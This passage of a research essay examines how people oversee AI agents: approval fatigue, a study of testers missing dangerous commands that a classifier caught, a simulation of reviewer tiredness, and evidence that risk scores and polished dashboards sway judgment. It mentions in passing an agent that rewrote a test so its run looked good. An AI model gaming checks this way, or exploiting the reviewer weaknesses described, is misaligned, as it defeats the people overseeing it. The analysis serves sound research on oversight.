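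*A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* tries to supply the missing standard with a model that calculates the best way to divide attention in a flight simulation with one automated task and assigns a penalty to departures from it. When the model was applied to existing data, people with steady, highly reliable automation did incur higher penalties for their monitoring. But their monitoring became more efficient over time, which is hard to reconcile with growing complacency.

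For someone reviewing an agent's runs, a simple standard is to check when

*p* × *d* × *L* > *c*

Here *p* is the chance that the run is a failure, *d* is the chance that a check would find the failure, *L* is the loss avoided by finding it, and *c* is the cost of the check. The left-hand side is the loss that a check prevents on average.

Take a check that finds half of all failures (*d* = 0.5) and costs $2 of a reviewer's time, where a failure that gets through costs $10,000:

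| Chance of failure (*p*) | Average loss prevented by a check | Cost of the check | Worth checking? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | $5.00 | $2.00 | Yes |
| 1 in 2,500 | $2.00 | $2.00 | Break-even |
| 1 in 9,500 | $0.53 | $2.00 | No |

The top row uses the failure rate from the base-rate example before the monitor ran, and the bottom row uses the rate after it showed green. If the monitor is as good as that example assumes, a reviewer is right to stop reading green runs.

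This changes when the stakes are higher. If a failure would cost $100,000, a check on a run with a 1 in 9,500 chance of failure prevents $5.26 in losses on average and is worth doing. A reviewer who sees the same green badge on two changes may therefore be justified in skipping the check on a page's layout but not on the customer database. If the badge reflects only the chance of failure, the reviewer still has to estimate what a failure would cost.

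The value of a check also depends on how many failures it finds. At a failure rate of 1 in 1,000, a tired reviewer who finds only one failure in ten prevents $1 of loss per check, which is less than the $2 the check costs. But more thorough checks aren't always better. A careful ten-minute read that cost $20 and found 90% of failures would prevent $9 of loss at the same failure rate. The quick look would be the better choice, so a reviewer who skims is not necessarily lazy.

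The reviewer doesn't know the true *p* and has to act on an estimate. A display does harm when it lowers that estimate without lowering the true *p*. For example, a broken monitor might show green for every run while 1 run in 1,000 still fails. The reviewer believes that only 1 in 9,500 green runs fails, and stops checking. Over 1,000 runs, this saves $2,000 of the reviewer's time but allows $5,000 of losses that checking would have prevented. With a working monitor, skipping 1,000 green runs saves the same $2,000 and allows only about $530 of such losses.

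The rule counts only the loss that a check prevents on that run. But a check also helps the team learn whether failures are as rare as they think, which matters because a reviewer can't tell from a long series of good outcomes which monitor they have. That is a reason to read a few green runs even when the rule doesn't call for it. The rule also ignores the loss from sending back good work by mistake, which is a reason to check a little less.

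The rule shows what is wrong with the habits in the laboratory studies. Checking less when failures are rare is partly sensible, because *p* has fallen. But the rule doesn't include the number of prompts a reviewer has already clicked through. If a reviewer checks much less at the end of a session than at the beginning while the risk and the stakes stay the same, one of those rates of checking is wrong, unless tiredness has made the checks worse or harder to do.

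### Anthropic's approval study

The most direct evidence about people approving an agent's actions comes from a study Anthropic published in August 2026. Its 1,053 paid testers caught 143 (13.6%) of the dangerous commands slipped in among their prompts, while the company's automatic classifier caught 937 (89%). The testers worked in an environment built for the study, where dangerous commands did not run even if a tester approved them. They knew they were being evaluated but not which behaviour the study measured.

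The testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The classifier did equally well throughout.

Habituation would predict the fall from 17% to 5%, but each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the study didn't measure the same person early and late. The testers who got through 50 prompts may have been faster and less careful from the start. Five out of six testers who saw the command early also missed it, before many prompts had piled up. Habits from other software and having nothing to lose might explain some of these misses, and some testers may not have understood the commands.

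Anthropic also reports that the classifier blocked 800 commands that a tester approved, while testers blocked 6 that the classifier allowed. The other cells of the table follow by subtraction:

| | Tester caught it | Tester approved it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Classifier blocked it** | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| **Classifier allowed it** | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| **Total** | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

The testers and the classifier do not appear to have been independent safety checks. Testers caught 6 of the 116 commands that the classifier missed, but would have caught about 16 (13.6%) if the two checks were independent. A gap that large would arise by chance less than 1% of the time, if each tester's decision counts as a separate case. The most likely explanation is that some commands were harder than others for both people and the classifier to recognize as dangerous.

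As a result, the testers added very little to the classifier. Together, the testers and the classifier caught 943 commands, or 89.6%, compared with 89.0% for the classifier alone. A company that multiplied the two miss rates would expect about 9.5% of such commands to get past both, but 10.4% did. The difference is small here only because the testers caught so few. It could also differ for people who saw only the few commands that a classifier was unsure about, since they would have far fewer prompts to review.

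There are good reasons to be careful with this study. The testers had nothing to lose, and the experiment by Busse and colleagues suggests that people click more carefully when they have something at stake. Anthropic had an interest in the result, because it makes the classifier and was arguing for turning it on by default. Simon Willison, an independent software developer, wrote when the study came out that he found it entirely believable that people tire of confirming actions, but he noted that the classifier would still let through 11% of the dangerous ones. Anthropic also didn't vary the display, so the study doesn't show whether a score, a colour or a better explanation would have helped.

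Anthropic also has some evidence from real work, where people had something at stake. It looked at sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, and had a model grade the harm in each. Among sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a serious harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of sessions that used the classifier instead. But users chose which mode to use, and people who approve by hand may do so because they work on riskier systems. The sample also includes only flagged sessions from users who had agreed to share their data.

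Instead of answering every prompt, many users have turned some or all of them off. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without asking, and most of these rules were broad enough to allow practically anything. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks switched off. An approval rate calculated from the remaining prompts leaves out the actions that ran without anyone being asked.

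Users reject 39% of plans but only 3% of single prompts, which suggests that the format of a request matters. A plan arrives once, before the work starts, and describes something the user cares about. But plans may also deserve rejection more often. A user may reject a safe plan because they want a different approach, whereas there is rarely more than one sensible way to list the files in a folder. Under the checking rule, a plan also deserves more attention than a single command if it is more likely to be wrong and its errors would do more harm. To separate the two explanations, someone would have to present the same decision in both formats.

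### When asking more often makes oversight worse

If people check less carefully with every prompt, then each unnecessary prompt makes them check later ones less carefully. Turan simulated this using the same 125 agent actions that the three personas rated. In the simulation, a guard program gives each action a risk score, lets actions below a threshold go ahead, and escalates the rest to a human reviewer. Lowering the threshold gives the reviewer more actions to check.

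The simulated reviewer gets tired according to this formula:

*r* = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, *n* − *C*))

Here *r* is the chance that the reviewer judges a dangerous action correctly, *n* is the number of actions reviewed so far, and *C* is the reviewer's capacity. With a capacity of 25, the reviewer makes no mistakes on the first 25 actions. After that, *r* falls by two percentage points with each action. It reaches 50% at the fiftieth action and 20% at the sixty-fifth, where it stays.

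Turan tried three capacities and looked for the share of actions that the guard should escalate to let the fewest dangerous ones through:

| Reviewer's capacity | Best share to escalate | Dangerous actions let through at that share | Dangerous actions let through if the guard escalates everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

In every case, safety is highest when the guard escalates well under 100% of actions. If it escalates too few, dangerous actions go ahead unreviewed, but too many wear out the reviewer before many of the dangerous ones arrive.

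In this model, an action that the guard allows gets no human check, while an escalated one always has at least a 20% chance of being judged correctly. Escalating an action therefore never makes that action more dangerous, and can only do harm by tiring the reviewer for later ones. The way to improve oversight is to take safe actions out of the queue, which requires a guard that can tell them from dangerous ones.

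Turan assumed the fatigue curve rather than measuring it on real reviewers, and says that the peak follows from the curve's assumed shape. The simulated reviewer also never recovers. If reviewers tired much more slowly, or recovered after a break, escalating everything might be best. The set of actions is weighted heavily towards hard cases, and "dangerous" includes actions that merely needed approval, so the percentages in the table don't show how much danger gets through in practice.

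Anthropic's figures are the closest thing to a measurement of such a curve, and they look rather different from Turan's. Turan's simulated reviewer starts out perfect, while Anthropic's testers started at about 17%. As a rough illustration, suppose a session of 100 prompts contains one dangerous command at a random point, and people catch 17% of such commands in the first 50 prompts and 5% after that. The reviewer has an 11% chance of catching the command. If a guard removed 50 harmless prompts and kept the dangerous one, that chance would rise to 17%, but the reviewer would still approve the dangerous command about five times out of six.

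## How a risk score changes the judgment of the person who reads it

Risk scores affect even people who are alert, experienced and trying to judge for themselves. Fatigue is a separate problem, since a tired reviewer may approve almost anything, whatever the screen shows. Most of the evidence on scores comes from aviation, medicine, courts and child welfare, and it includes cases where people overruled a bad score.

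The 92 on the session change could have swayed the colleague in any of three ways. Anchoring means that the reader starts from the number, so someone who would have rated the change 60 rates it 75 or 80. Substitution is the plainest form of automation bias, in which the colleague accepts the number and never opens the test file. Responsibility can also shift to the score, because "the tool gave it 92" is easier to say after a bad release than "I thought it looked fine". Opening the test file would have prevented substitution, but a colleague who reads every line can still be anchored.

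### Pulled towards a number

Even a meaningless number can anchor a judgment. Requarth (2026), in *Why expertise won’t protect you from AI’s influence*, recounts an experiment in which German legal professionals rolled loaded dice before choosing a sentence, and the roll influenced the sentence. In another, researchers gave estate agents property listings with altered prices. The estate agents anchored on those prices as heavily as students did. The students admitted this, but the estate agents mostly insisted that they had relied on the property and their professional judgment.

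A trust score usually carries some information, so moving towards it isn't necessarily a mistake. Psychologists measure the move with the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final judgment − first judgment) ÷ (advice − first judgment)

If the colleague would have said 60, sees 92 and settles on 76, the weight is 16 ÷ 32, or 0.5. A weight of 0 means ignoring the advice, and 1 means adopting it. A weight near 0.5 is sensible when the advice is independent of the person's own judgment and about as good. *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which people typically moved only about 30% of the way towards advice, and a study in which general practitioners moved 54% of the way towards an AI's estimates of cancer risk.

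Rosbach and colleagues asked 28 trained pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images, and to do it again at least two weeks later with an AI's estimate on the screen. The AI's estimate influenced the final answer nearly as much as the expert's own earlier estimate did, and time pressure increased its influence. The AI made the experts more accurate overall. But wrong AI estimates also led experts to abandon answers they had first got right, at a rate of about 7%. Time pressure didn't make these reversals more common, but it made the resulting errors larger. More experienced experts relied on the AI less.

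If reviewers of agents behave similarly, a score of 92 influences the reviewer's approval, so the two are not independent assessments.

### Following the aid instead of the instruments

In 1999, Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick published the best-known experiment on substitution. They put 80 students in a simple flight simulator. Half had a computer aid that announced events and recommended what to do, and the other half had only their instruments. According to Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000), the researchers warned the first group that the aid could make mistakes and told everyone that the instruments were always right.

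People with the aid missed 41% of the events it did not flag, while people without it missed 3% of the same events. People followed the aid's recommendations about 65% of the time when the instruments contradicted them.

In *Automation*, a report to NASA, Skitka writes that the aid stayed silent on 6 of the 100 events and gave a wrong instruction on another 6. All but one of the people with the aid followed at least one wrong instruction. People underestimated how often the aid announced events, guessing 81% on average when the true figure was 94%.

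The aid still helped overall. People who had it responded correctly to an average of 88.7 of the 100 events, compared with 83.7 for people without it. On the 88 events where the aid worked, people with it got 94% right, compared with 82% for people without it. On the 12 where it failed, people with it got only 47% right, while the totals imply that people without it got nearly all of them right. If those rates held, the aid would have stopped helping overall once it failed on about one event in five, or on fewer if its failures fell on the events that mattered most.

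People in the simulator could have followed the wrong instructions because they never looked at the instruments, or because they looked and believed the computer anyway. To find out which, Skitka gave 70 students a written scenario in which a flight computer and the engine gauges disagreed about which engine to shut down, and told them how reliable each source was. The students showed no overall preference for the computer and mostly went with the more reliable source. Skitka concluded that people in the simulator had failed to check the instruments, which is substitution. The comparison isn't exact, however, because the students didn't also have to steer an aircraft.

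Professional pilots were also vulnerable. Aviation Today describes a simulated flight in which nearly all of them shut down an engine after a false fire alert, although the researchers had reminded them that five other indicators were available. Afterwards, the pilots said that the alert alone would not have been enough to diagnose a fire. Mosier, Skitka and Heers report that pilots were also likely to "remember" expected cues that weren't there. A reviewer's account of what they checked may therefore be unreliable.

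### Radiologists with a wrong suggestion

Radiologists sort mammograms into standard categories, called BI-RADS, that help doctors decide what to do next. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms, each shown with a category that supposedly came from an AI. The first ten suggested categories were correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

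| Experience | Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 11 | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 5 | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the very experienced group got most of these mammograms wrong. Its members had practised for more than 15 years on average, according to *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), a press release from RSNA, the society that publishes the journal.

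The three groups were almost equally accurate when the suggestion was right, and their difference in skill appeared only when it was wrong. A manager who looked at ordinary results would have had trouble telling the groups apart. Reviewers of agents could be just as hard to tell apart, because if the score is usually right, a reviewer who reads every trace will make nearly the same decisions as one who just follows the score.

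The drops in the table overstate the harm from wrong suggestions. Every reading came with a suggestion, so correct suggestions may account for some of the correct answers in the third column. A 2026 review, *Augmentation or erosion?*, also notes that the AI was simulated, so the figures can't be applied directly to practice.

Studies that compare people's answers before and after AI feedback find smaller losses. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, a study of radiography, wrong feedback lowered accuracy by 4.8 percentage points overall and by 9.6 points among students, while correct feedback raised it by 13.4 points overall. In a trial described in *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), the model was wrong in 120 of 5,264 assisted readings. Pathologists adopted its error, with a loss of accuracy, in 12 of those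 120 readings, or a tenth.

The closest medical parallel to a trust score is an experiment by Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues (2026), in *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*. They gave 20 radiology residents written reports of invented breast imaging cases. Each report included an "AI estimated malignancy risk" as a percentage and a short statement interpreting it. Half of the percentages were badly wrong, usually by about 40 percentage points.

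When the numbers were wrong, junior residents managed 45.3% of cases correctly, down from 77.3%. For cancers, their share fell from 92% to 48%. Senior residents, who had all completed a rotation in breast imaging, dropped only from 90.7% to 89.3%.

Surprisingly, fourth- and fifth-year residents resisted wrong numbers much better than Dratsch's very experienced radiologists resisted wrong categories. This may be because the residents read the relevant findings in words, while the radiologists had to find them in an image. The residents' numbers were also so far off that a clear description of the findings could show they were wrong. But each group had only ten residents, so the size of the difference is uncertain.

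Requarth describes a study of 50 professional mammogram readers in which the six most skilled became worse at detecting difficult cancers when they used a computer aid. A score can also change how confident a reader feels without changing their answer. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, residents sometimes kept their rating but changed their confidence after seeing the AI's output, mainly because, they said, they trusted the AI over their first judgment.

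### Responsibility and the cost of disagreeing

The evidence that people shift responsibility to an aid is weaker. In Skitka's simulator study, people who said the aid let them off-load responsibility made more errors of both kinds. But they were asked after the session, so their answers may partly describe what they had done.

Skitka also tested whether a second crew member would help, and found no significant effect on either kind of error. Training people about these specific errors reduced the number of wrong instructions they followed from 3.8 out of 6 to 2.6, but it didn't help them notice events that the aid missed.

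Mosier and colleagues tried to make pilots feel accountable, but this had no significant effect. Pilots who already felt accountable double-checked more and made fewer errors. They may have been more careful people to begin with, so we can't assume that putting a reviewer's name on an approval will lead to more checking or fewer errors.

Disagreeing with a score can also take more work than accepting it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked an AI's suggestions in an annotation task. They were less likely to correct wrong suggestions when a correction took extra effort. Approving the session change took one click, while objecting would have meant writing a comment to explain the problem and probably looking at the change again later.

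### Call workers who overruled a faulty score

Call workers at the child welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, decide which reports of possible abuse or neglect to investigate. In August 2016, the county began showing them a risk score from 1 to 20 that estimates how likely a child is to be removed from home or to be the subject of another call. If the estimated risk of removal is high enough, the screen labels the case a "mandatory screen-in", and the worker can decline to investigate only with a supervisor's approval.

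A technical fault then fed wrong data into some of the scores. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) recalculated the scores for 11,802 reports and compared them with the scores workers had seen. Among cases with a displayed score between 11 and 15, workers investigated almost 60% of those whose score was too low, but only about 30% of the rest. Their suspicions were usually right, as more than half of the underestimated cases they investigated went on to receive services, compared with 15% of the others.

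Workers investigated 66% of all cases with the mandatory label and 57% of those given the label by mistake. They overrode the other 43% of mistaken labels, even though this required a supervisor's approval. Investigating a mislabelled case was not always an error, because most of the faulty scores were close to the correct ones and many of these families may have needed a visit anyway.

The workers paid some attention to the tool. Before they had it, they investigated 58% of the cases that would have received the mandatory label, and afterwards they investigated 71%.

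This is better evidence than most laboratory studies provide, because the workers were making real decisions about children. But they may not have known the scores were wrong, since they could reach a sound decision from the call and the county's records without noticing any fault in the number. They were less successful with scores that were too high. Outside the highest group, they investigated overestimated cases about as often as correctly scored ones.

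### Judges and selective adherence

Courts in the United States use risk scores to help judges decide whether to jail a defendant before trial. Reformers hoped the scores would sharply reduce the number of people held. In their review, De-Arteaga and colleagues cite a 2018 report by Doleac and Stevenson that found no effect, and another study that found a smaller reduction than hoped. They attribute these results largely to wide differences in how far judges followed the scores.

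De-Arteaga and colleagues write that people who see a risk score may predict better than people who don't, but still do worse than the score alone. They cite experiments by Green and Chen (2019) as evidence that people may also use scores in ways that widen racial gaps. Field research from Kentucky similarly found that judges overrode low and moderate risk scores more often for Black defendants than for white ones.

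Human errors made some sentencing recommendations in Maryland too harsh or too lenient, creating a natural experiment much like the one in Allegheny County. For violent offences, judges tended to accept recommendations that were mistakenly lenient but used their own judgment to discount those that were mistakenly harsh.

Rosenthal-von der Pütten and Sach (2024) report in *Michael is better than Mehmet* that participants in their study showed no general automation bias but were more likely to follow a negative assessment if it concerned someone from a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc call this sort of pattern selective adherence, which means following an algorithm's advice when it fits what one already believes.

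Rosenthal-von der Pütten and Sach asked 260 people to review scores for job applicants, and gave some of them scores that were biased against a group. People changed the biased scores more often than the fair ones, but when the researchers asked directly, about 60% of those given biased scores had not noticed the bias. People with more negative attitudes towards the applicants were less likely to notice it.

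A high override rate is therefore weak evidence of good oversight. A developer who dislikes a coding agent may examine its high scores and accept its low ones, while a colleague who wants the feature released does the opposite. Judging whether their overrides are good requires comparing them with how the runs turned out.

### People who reject good advice

The psychologist Berkeley Dietvorst and colleagues coined the term "algorithm aversion" for people's tendency to abandon an algorithm after seeing it make mistakes. In the studies De-Arteaga and colleagues summarise, people sometimes preferred human judgment even when they had clear evidence that the algorithm was more accurate. Letting people adjust the algorithm's output a little made them more willing to use it.

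Aversion to risk scores can look like vigilance, because someone who ignores every score won't be misled by a wrong one. Researchers can't distinguish the two with an experiment that offers only wrong advice.

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile. After most answers, an AI or a human analyst offered advice, which was right or wrong at random, and participants could change their answers. People with the least knowledge and experience of AI changed their answer after AI advice about 20% of the time. The rate was 25% for people with moderate knowledge and experience and 16% for those with the most.

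Horowitz and Kahn take this to mean that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in AI and more knowledge corrects that overconfidence. But their figures include any change of answer, whether the advice was right or wrong, so a lower rate isn't necessarily better. The upper end of the curve is also based on few people, since three quarters of participants scored below about 0.31 on a scale that ran to about 0.9.

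A follow-up study, *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), measured responses to correct and incorrect AI advice separately. It compared 236 cadets at the US military academy at West Point with 702 members of the public of similar age and education. In trials with easier images where the AI contradicted a participant's first answer, cadets switched to a wrong answer 3.9% of the time and the public 9.0%. Both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of these trials.

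The cadets were better at resisting bad advice, but no better at accepting good advice. Kahn and colleagues suggest that training and exposure to AI may explain their resistance. The cadets also identified 77% of aircraft correctly in practice rounds, while the public identified 52%, barely better than guessing. The difference in resisting bad advice remained after adjusting for practice scores and AI background, and neither of those predicted who followed wrong advice. The researchers surveyed the two groups three years apart, so the cause of the difference is still unclear.

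Much of this effect may occur with any advice, whether it comes from a machine or a person. Cadets changed their answers almost as often after advice from a human analyst (6.1%) as after advice from an AI (6.5%). *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) describes a study by Gaube and colleagues in which all the advice was written by people but some was labelled as AI output. Wrong advice reduced accuracy under either label.

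### Why some people resisted

The studies differ in the evidence people had besides the score, their experience, their time and the cost of overriding.

| Study | Other evidence | Experience | Time and cost of overriding | Response to a wrong score or suggestion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skitka, simulator | Perfectly accurate instruments on the same screen | Two short practice flights | Seconds to respond while steering; no approval needed | Followed 65% of wrong instructions |
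| Dratsch and colleagues | The mammogram, which they had to interpret | From inexperienced to very experienced | No approval needed | Rated 20% to 46% correctly |
| Dusunceli Atman and colleagues | Written findings | Junior and senior residents | No approval needed | Juniors managed 45% correctly, seniors 89% |
| De-Arteaga and colleagues | The call and the county's records | Trained to decide without a score | Time to look at records; supervisor's approval for the highest risks | Turned down 43% of mistaken mandatory labels |

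People clearly do not always use other evidence just because it is on the screen. The students in the simulator had instruments in front of them that they knew were perfect, but they had to take their attention off the steering to check one, and the aid gave them a reason not to check. The call workers had messier evidence but used it better, perhaps because dealing with the call was part of their job whatever the score was.

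Experience seems to help most when people can use it to form their own view. The call workers had learned to read the records before the score existed, and the senior residents had done a breast imaging rotation. Years of practice protected Dratsch's radiologists less and didn't stop the pilots from shutting down a healthy engine.

People rely more on the number under time pressure, as the pathologists did. They probably also override it less when overriding is harder, but workers in Allegheny County corrected overestimates mainly in the highest-scoring group, which included the cases where they needed a supervisor's approval, perhaps because the biggest errors were also the easiest to recognise.

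These comparisons are between studies that differ in many ways at once, and nobody has varied all four conditions in one experiment. De-Arteaga and colleagues studied past decisions, so they could only suggest reasons for the workers' success. I think a person probably resists a bad score when the job requires them to look at the evidence anyway and they know how to interpret it.

### What carries over to agents

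A child welfare or pretrial score predicts what people will do, which nobody can check on the day of the decision. A judge can't yet know whether a defendant will come to court, for example. A trust score for a finished run rates work that already exists, so the colleague could have opened the rewritten test and seen the problem.

De-Arteaga and colleagues point out that most research on automation bias uses tasks whose answers people could in principle find, such as diagnosing a fault, while most research on algorithm aversion uses predictions about the future. If that difference matters, reviewers of finished runs are more like the pilots and radiologists than like the judges, and over-reliance is the greater danger. Approving an action in advance involves both kinds of task, because a reviewer can read the command but has to predict some of its effects.

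If a team rechecks a sample of approved agent runs, it can find out within days whether the score was wrong. A court may wait months for an outcome, and it never learns whether a defendant it jailed would have returned for trial. Reviewers of agents could therefore learn much faster than judges when to distrust a score.

These figures don't carry over to agent scores, because mammogram categories, child risk scores and agent scores differ in how serious a mistake is and how hard it is to check. Advice has influenced people's judgment in so many settings that it probably does so in code review too, but how strongly depends on the reviewer and the display.

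The Allegheny result may also depend on experience that is becoming harder to get. The call workers had learned to judge cases without a score before the tool was introduced. De-Arteaga and colleagues ask whether workers who started afterward would do as well, and the same question applies to developers whose first code reviews came with a score.

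## Whether a polished appearance makes people trust a display more

The colleague probably saw the 92 on a well-designed page, with clean type and a neat green badge. A professional finish has no bearing on whether an agent rewrote a test, but people may still take it as a sign of quality. Experiments with charts give this idea some support, but no published study appears to have varied the visual finish of an agent oversight dashboard while keeping its contents the same.

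### Attractive screens and charts

The idea goes back to 1995, when Masaaki Kurosu and Kaori Kashimura asked people to rate different layouts of a cash machine's controls. How easy a layout looked to use depended more on its beauty than on how well it suited the task. Noam Tractinsky and colleagues (2000) then let people use a simulated machine, which in some versions was slow and unreliable. After using it, people still rated the attractive versions as easier to use, while the faults had no such effect on their ratings. Designers call this the aesthetic-usability effect. But it concerns ease of use, and someone can find a dashboard easy to use without believing what it shows.

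According to Notes on Persuasion's *Beautiful Graphs Increase Trust*, the psychologists Chujun Lin and Mark Thornton asked people how beautiful they found 310 graphs from scientific publications, 110 from the news and 439 from social media, and how much they trusted each one. In all three groups, people trusted the more beautiful graphs more. This was also true when people judged more and less beautiful graphs of the same data, which suggests that the effect isn't only due to careful people producing both better data and better graphs.

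People seem to have trusted beautiful graphs more because they thought whoever made them was more competent. Once Lin and Thornton accounted for this, beauty had no significant further effect on trust.

A polished graph can be a sign of careful analysis if the same person did both, since someone who takes care over one may well take care over the other. On an agent dashboard, the vendor's designers made the screen and the agent did the work, so good and bad runs appear in the same polished template. Polish is also a poor clue when an agent builds the dashboard itself, because making it look professional then takes almost no effort. *Agentic Dashboards* (2026), which discusses dashboards of this kind, warns that they may appear correct even when the underlying analysis is flawed.

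More decoration doesn't necessarily bring more trust. Song, Cho and colleagues, in *Visualizing Trust*, had 148 people rate the credibility of bar charts from 1 to 7. Plain charts averaged 5.04, charts built from realistic images 4.88, and cartoon-style charts only 3.76. In a second experiment with 160 people, colour made charts more credible, while hand-drawn fonts and cartoon bars made them less so. (The paper contradicts itself on whether bars made from realistic images helped or hurt.)

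One participant trusted an illustrated chart because "someone was paid to make this aesthetically pleasing", while another preferred a plain one because it seemed to focus on the facts. Holistic News' *Your Brain Believes the Look, Not the Data* describes MIT research in which people suspected advertising when charts looked too beautiful, and thought charts in a default word-processor style looked honest. A plain grey dashboard might therefore reassure reviewers more than a colourful one.

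Song and colleagues also asked people to compare versions of the same chart, so participants had little except appearance to judge by. A reviewer who uses one dashboard all year can consider other things, such as whether its scores have been right, so a polished appearance probably affects their trust less.

### The chart that failed to persuade

Aner Tal and Brian Wansink made a bolder claim in 2014, that any chart makes a message more convincing, even a chart that adds nothing. "Graphs equal truthiness," Tal told Preston (2014), in *People Are More Swayed by Things That Look Sciencey*. Tal and Wansink showed people promotions for invented drugs, some with text alone and some with a trivial chart as well, and found that the chart increased belief in the drug.

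Dragicevic and Jansen (2017), in *Blinded with Science or Informed by Charts?*, suspected that the chart might instead have helped people see how well the drug worked, in which case their stronger belief in it would be reasonable. They ran four replications on two crowdsourcing platforms, with 623 people in all, and measured understanding as well as persuasion. Text with a chart was no more persuasive than text alone, and sometimes less. The chart seemed to improve understanding, though probably only very slightly.

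According to a note added to Preston's article in 2018, many of Wansink's papers have since been retracted or corrected because of problems with data. These problems don't prove this study wrong, but together with the failed replications they leave little reason to believe that a trivial chart persuades people just by being there.

Dragicevic and Jansen's findings don't undermine Lin and Thornton's result, because the studies tested different things. Lin and Thornton compared better-looking graphs with worse-looking ones, while Dragicevic and Jansen compared a chart with no chart. Lin and Thornton also asked people whether they trusted a graph, whereas participants in the drug studies were asked whether they believed what it was promoting. Someone could trust an attractive graph more without changing their mind about the drug. Similarly, a reviewer might rate a polished dashboard as more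 trustworthy without changing how they check.

### Panels that are accurate but useless

A whole screen of charts might increase people's trust more than a single chart, which may have little effect. In *Trust Junk and Evil Knobs*, Wall, Matzen and colleagues use "trust junk" to mean a visualisation that increases trust in a model but has no meaningful connection with the model or its data.

Correll, Havens and Nourani (2026), in *"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models*, tested this idea with a deliberately terrible model. It predicted that Black men would fail the bar exam, which lawyers must pass to practise, and that everyone else would pass. Eighty-three people each judged whether eight candidates would pass. One group saw the candidate's profile, the model's prediction and some information about where the model came from. A second group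 also saw statistics on the model's accuracy. A third saw all of this plus charts of the candidate's scores and short profiles of similar past candidates. The extra material was accurate, but it didn't help anyone judge whether the model was fair.

The third group agreed with the model 82.6% of the time, compared with 69.5% for the others. Its over-reliance rate was also higher, at 89.3% compared with 75.3%. People who saw the least were the most likely to notice a problem with race or gender, but only 12 of 28 did.

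One of the accurate but useless facts was that the model was right 93.7% of the time. Always predicting a pass would have been right 94.8% of the time. An accuracy figure means little without the base rate, as with the broken monitor that showed green for every run.

This is the best evidence that a fuller dashboard can make people rely on a bad system. But Correll and colleagues varied how much was on the screen, not its visual appeal, which they leave to future work. The extra panels listed grades and other details that the model never used, and the researchers expected people to infer that it did. The panels may therefore have increased reliance by giving people a false impression of the model, from which some may have reasoned quite carefully, rather than by looking impressive.

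An agent dashboard could create the same impression by showing charts of tool calls, response times and code complexity next to a score that depends on none of them.

### Reasons and numbers without content

Reassurance can also come from words. In an experiment by Ellen Langer and colleagues, a researcher asked people at a library photocopier for permission to go first. When the request was small, 60% agreed if given no reason and 94% if the researcher claimed to be in a rush. Almost as many, 93%, agreed when the reason was "because I have to make copies", which gives no information.

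Eiband, Buschek and colleagues (2019), in *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems*, tested this with a mock-up of a diet app. Thirty people planned meals for an imaginary mother who disliked salad, and the app recommended salad for lunch. Ten people saw no explanations, ten saw real ones, and ten saw "placebic" explanations, which have the form of a reason but no content. One placebic explanation was that the app needed their details "because they are necessary for the algorithm".

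| Explanation | Said they trusted the algorithm and its recommendations | Chose the salad |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Placebic | 9 of 10 | 4 of 10 |
| Real | 10 of 10 | 4 of 10 |

The difference in stated trust is unlikely to be due to chance, even with such small groups. The evidence for a difference in behaviour is weaker, since a gap of four to none would arise by chance about 9% of the time. The placebic version also had some content, since it told people they would get the best result by following the recommendation. Those who picked the salad said they wanted the best result for the mother, so they may have been responding to that promise rather than to the empty reason attached to it.

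Results from other studies conflict on whether bad explanations raise trust. In *Explaining the Unexplainable* (2024), an online experiment with 162 people, misleading explanations raised trust in an unreliable system. But in *My, my, how can I resist you?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues asked people to guess whether songs had won or lost the Eurovision Song Contest, and fewer people followed the AI when it came with a bogus explanation. Participants tended to go with their own intuition instead. The results may differ because most people have an opinion about a pop song, whereas people could hardly assess the first study's task for themselves. If so, empty reassurance is most dangerous on runs that the reviewer doesn't understand.

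Numbers can reassure people who don't understand them. *Explainability Pitfalls* (2021) describes a study by Upol Ehsan and colleagues of how people with and without a background in AI responded to three kinds of explanation from AI agents. Two were in ordinary language. The third consisted of Q-values, an agent's internal estimates of how good each possible action is, with no context to help people interpret them.

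Both groups put unwarranted faith in the numbers, for different reasons. People who knew about AI associated numbers with logical thinking, even when they couldn't fully understand the ones they saw. People who didn't know about AI couldn't make sense of the numbers and took that as a sign of intelligence. Both reactions could make a trust score of 750 out of 1,000 more convincing, particularly if its maker doesn't explain the scale. Fluent prose may have a similar effect. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which people mistook a chatbot's smooth style, or the mere presence of citations, for a sign of accuracy.

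### Realistic displays and expert users

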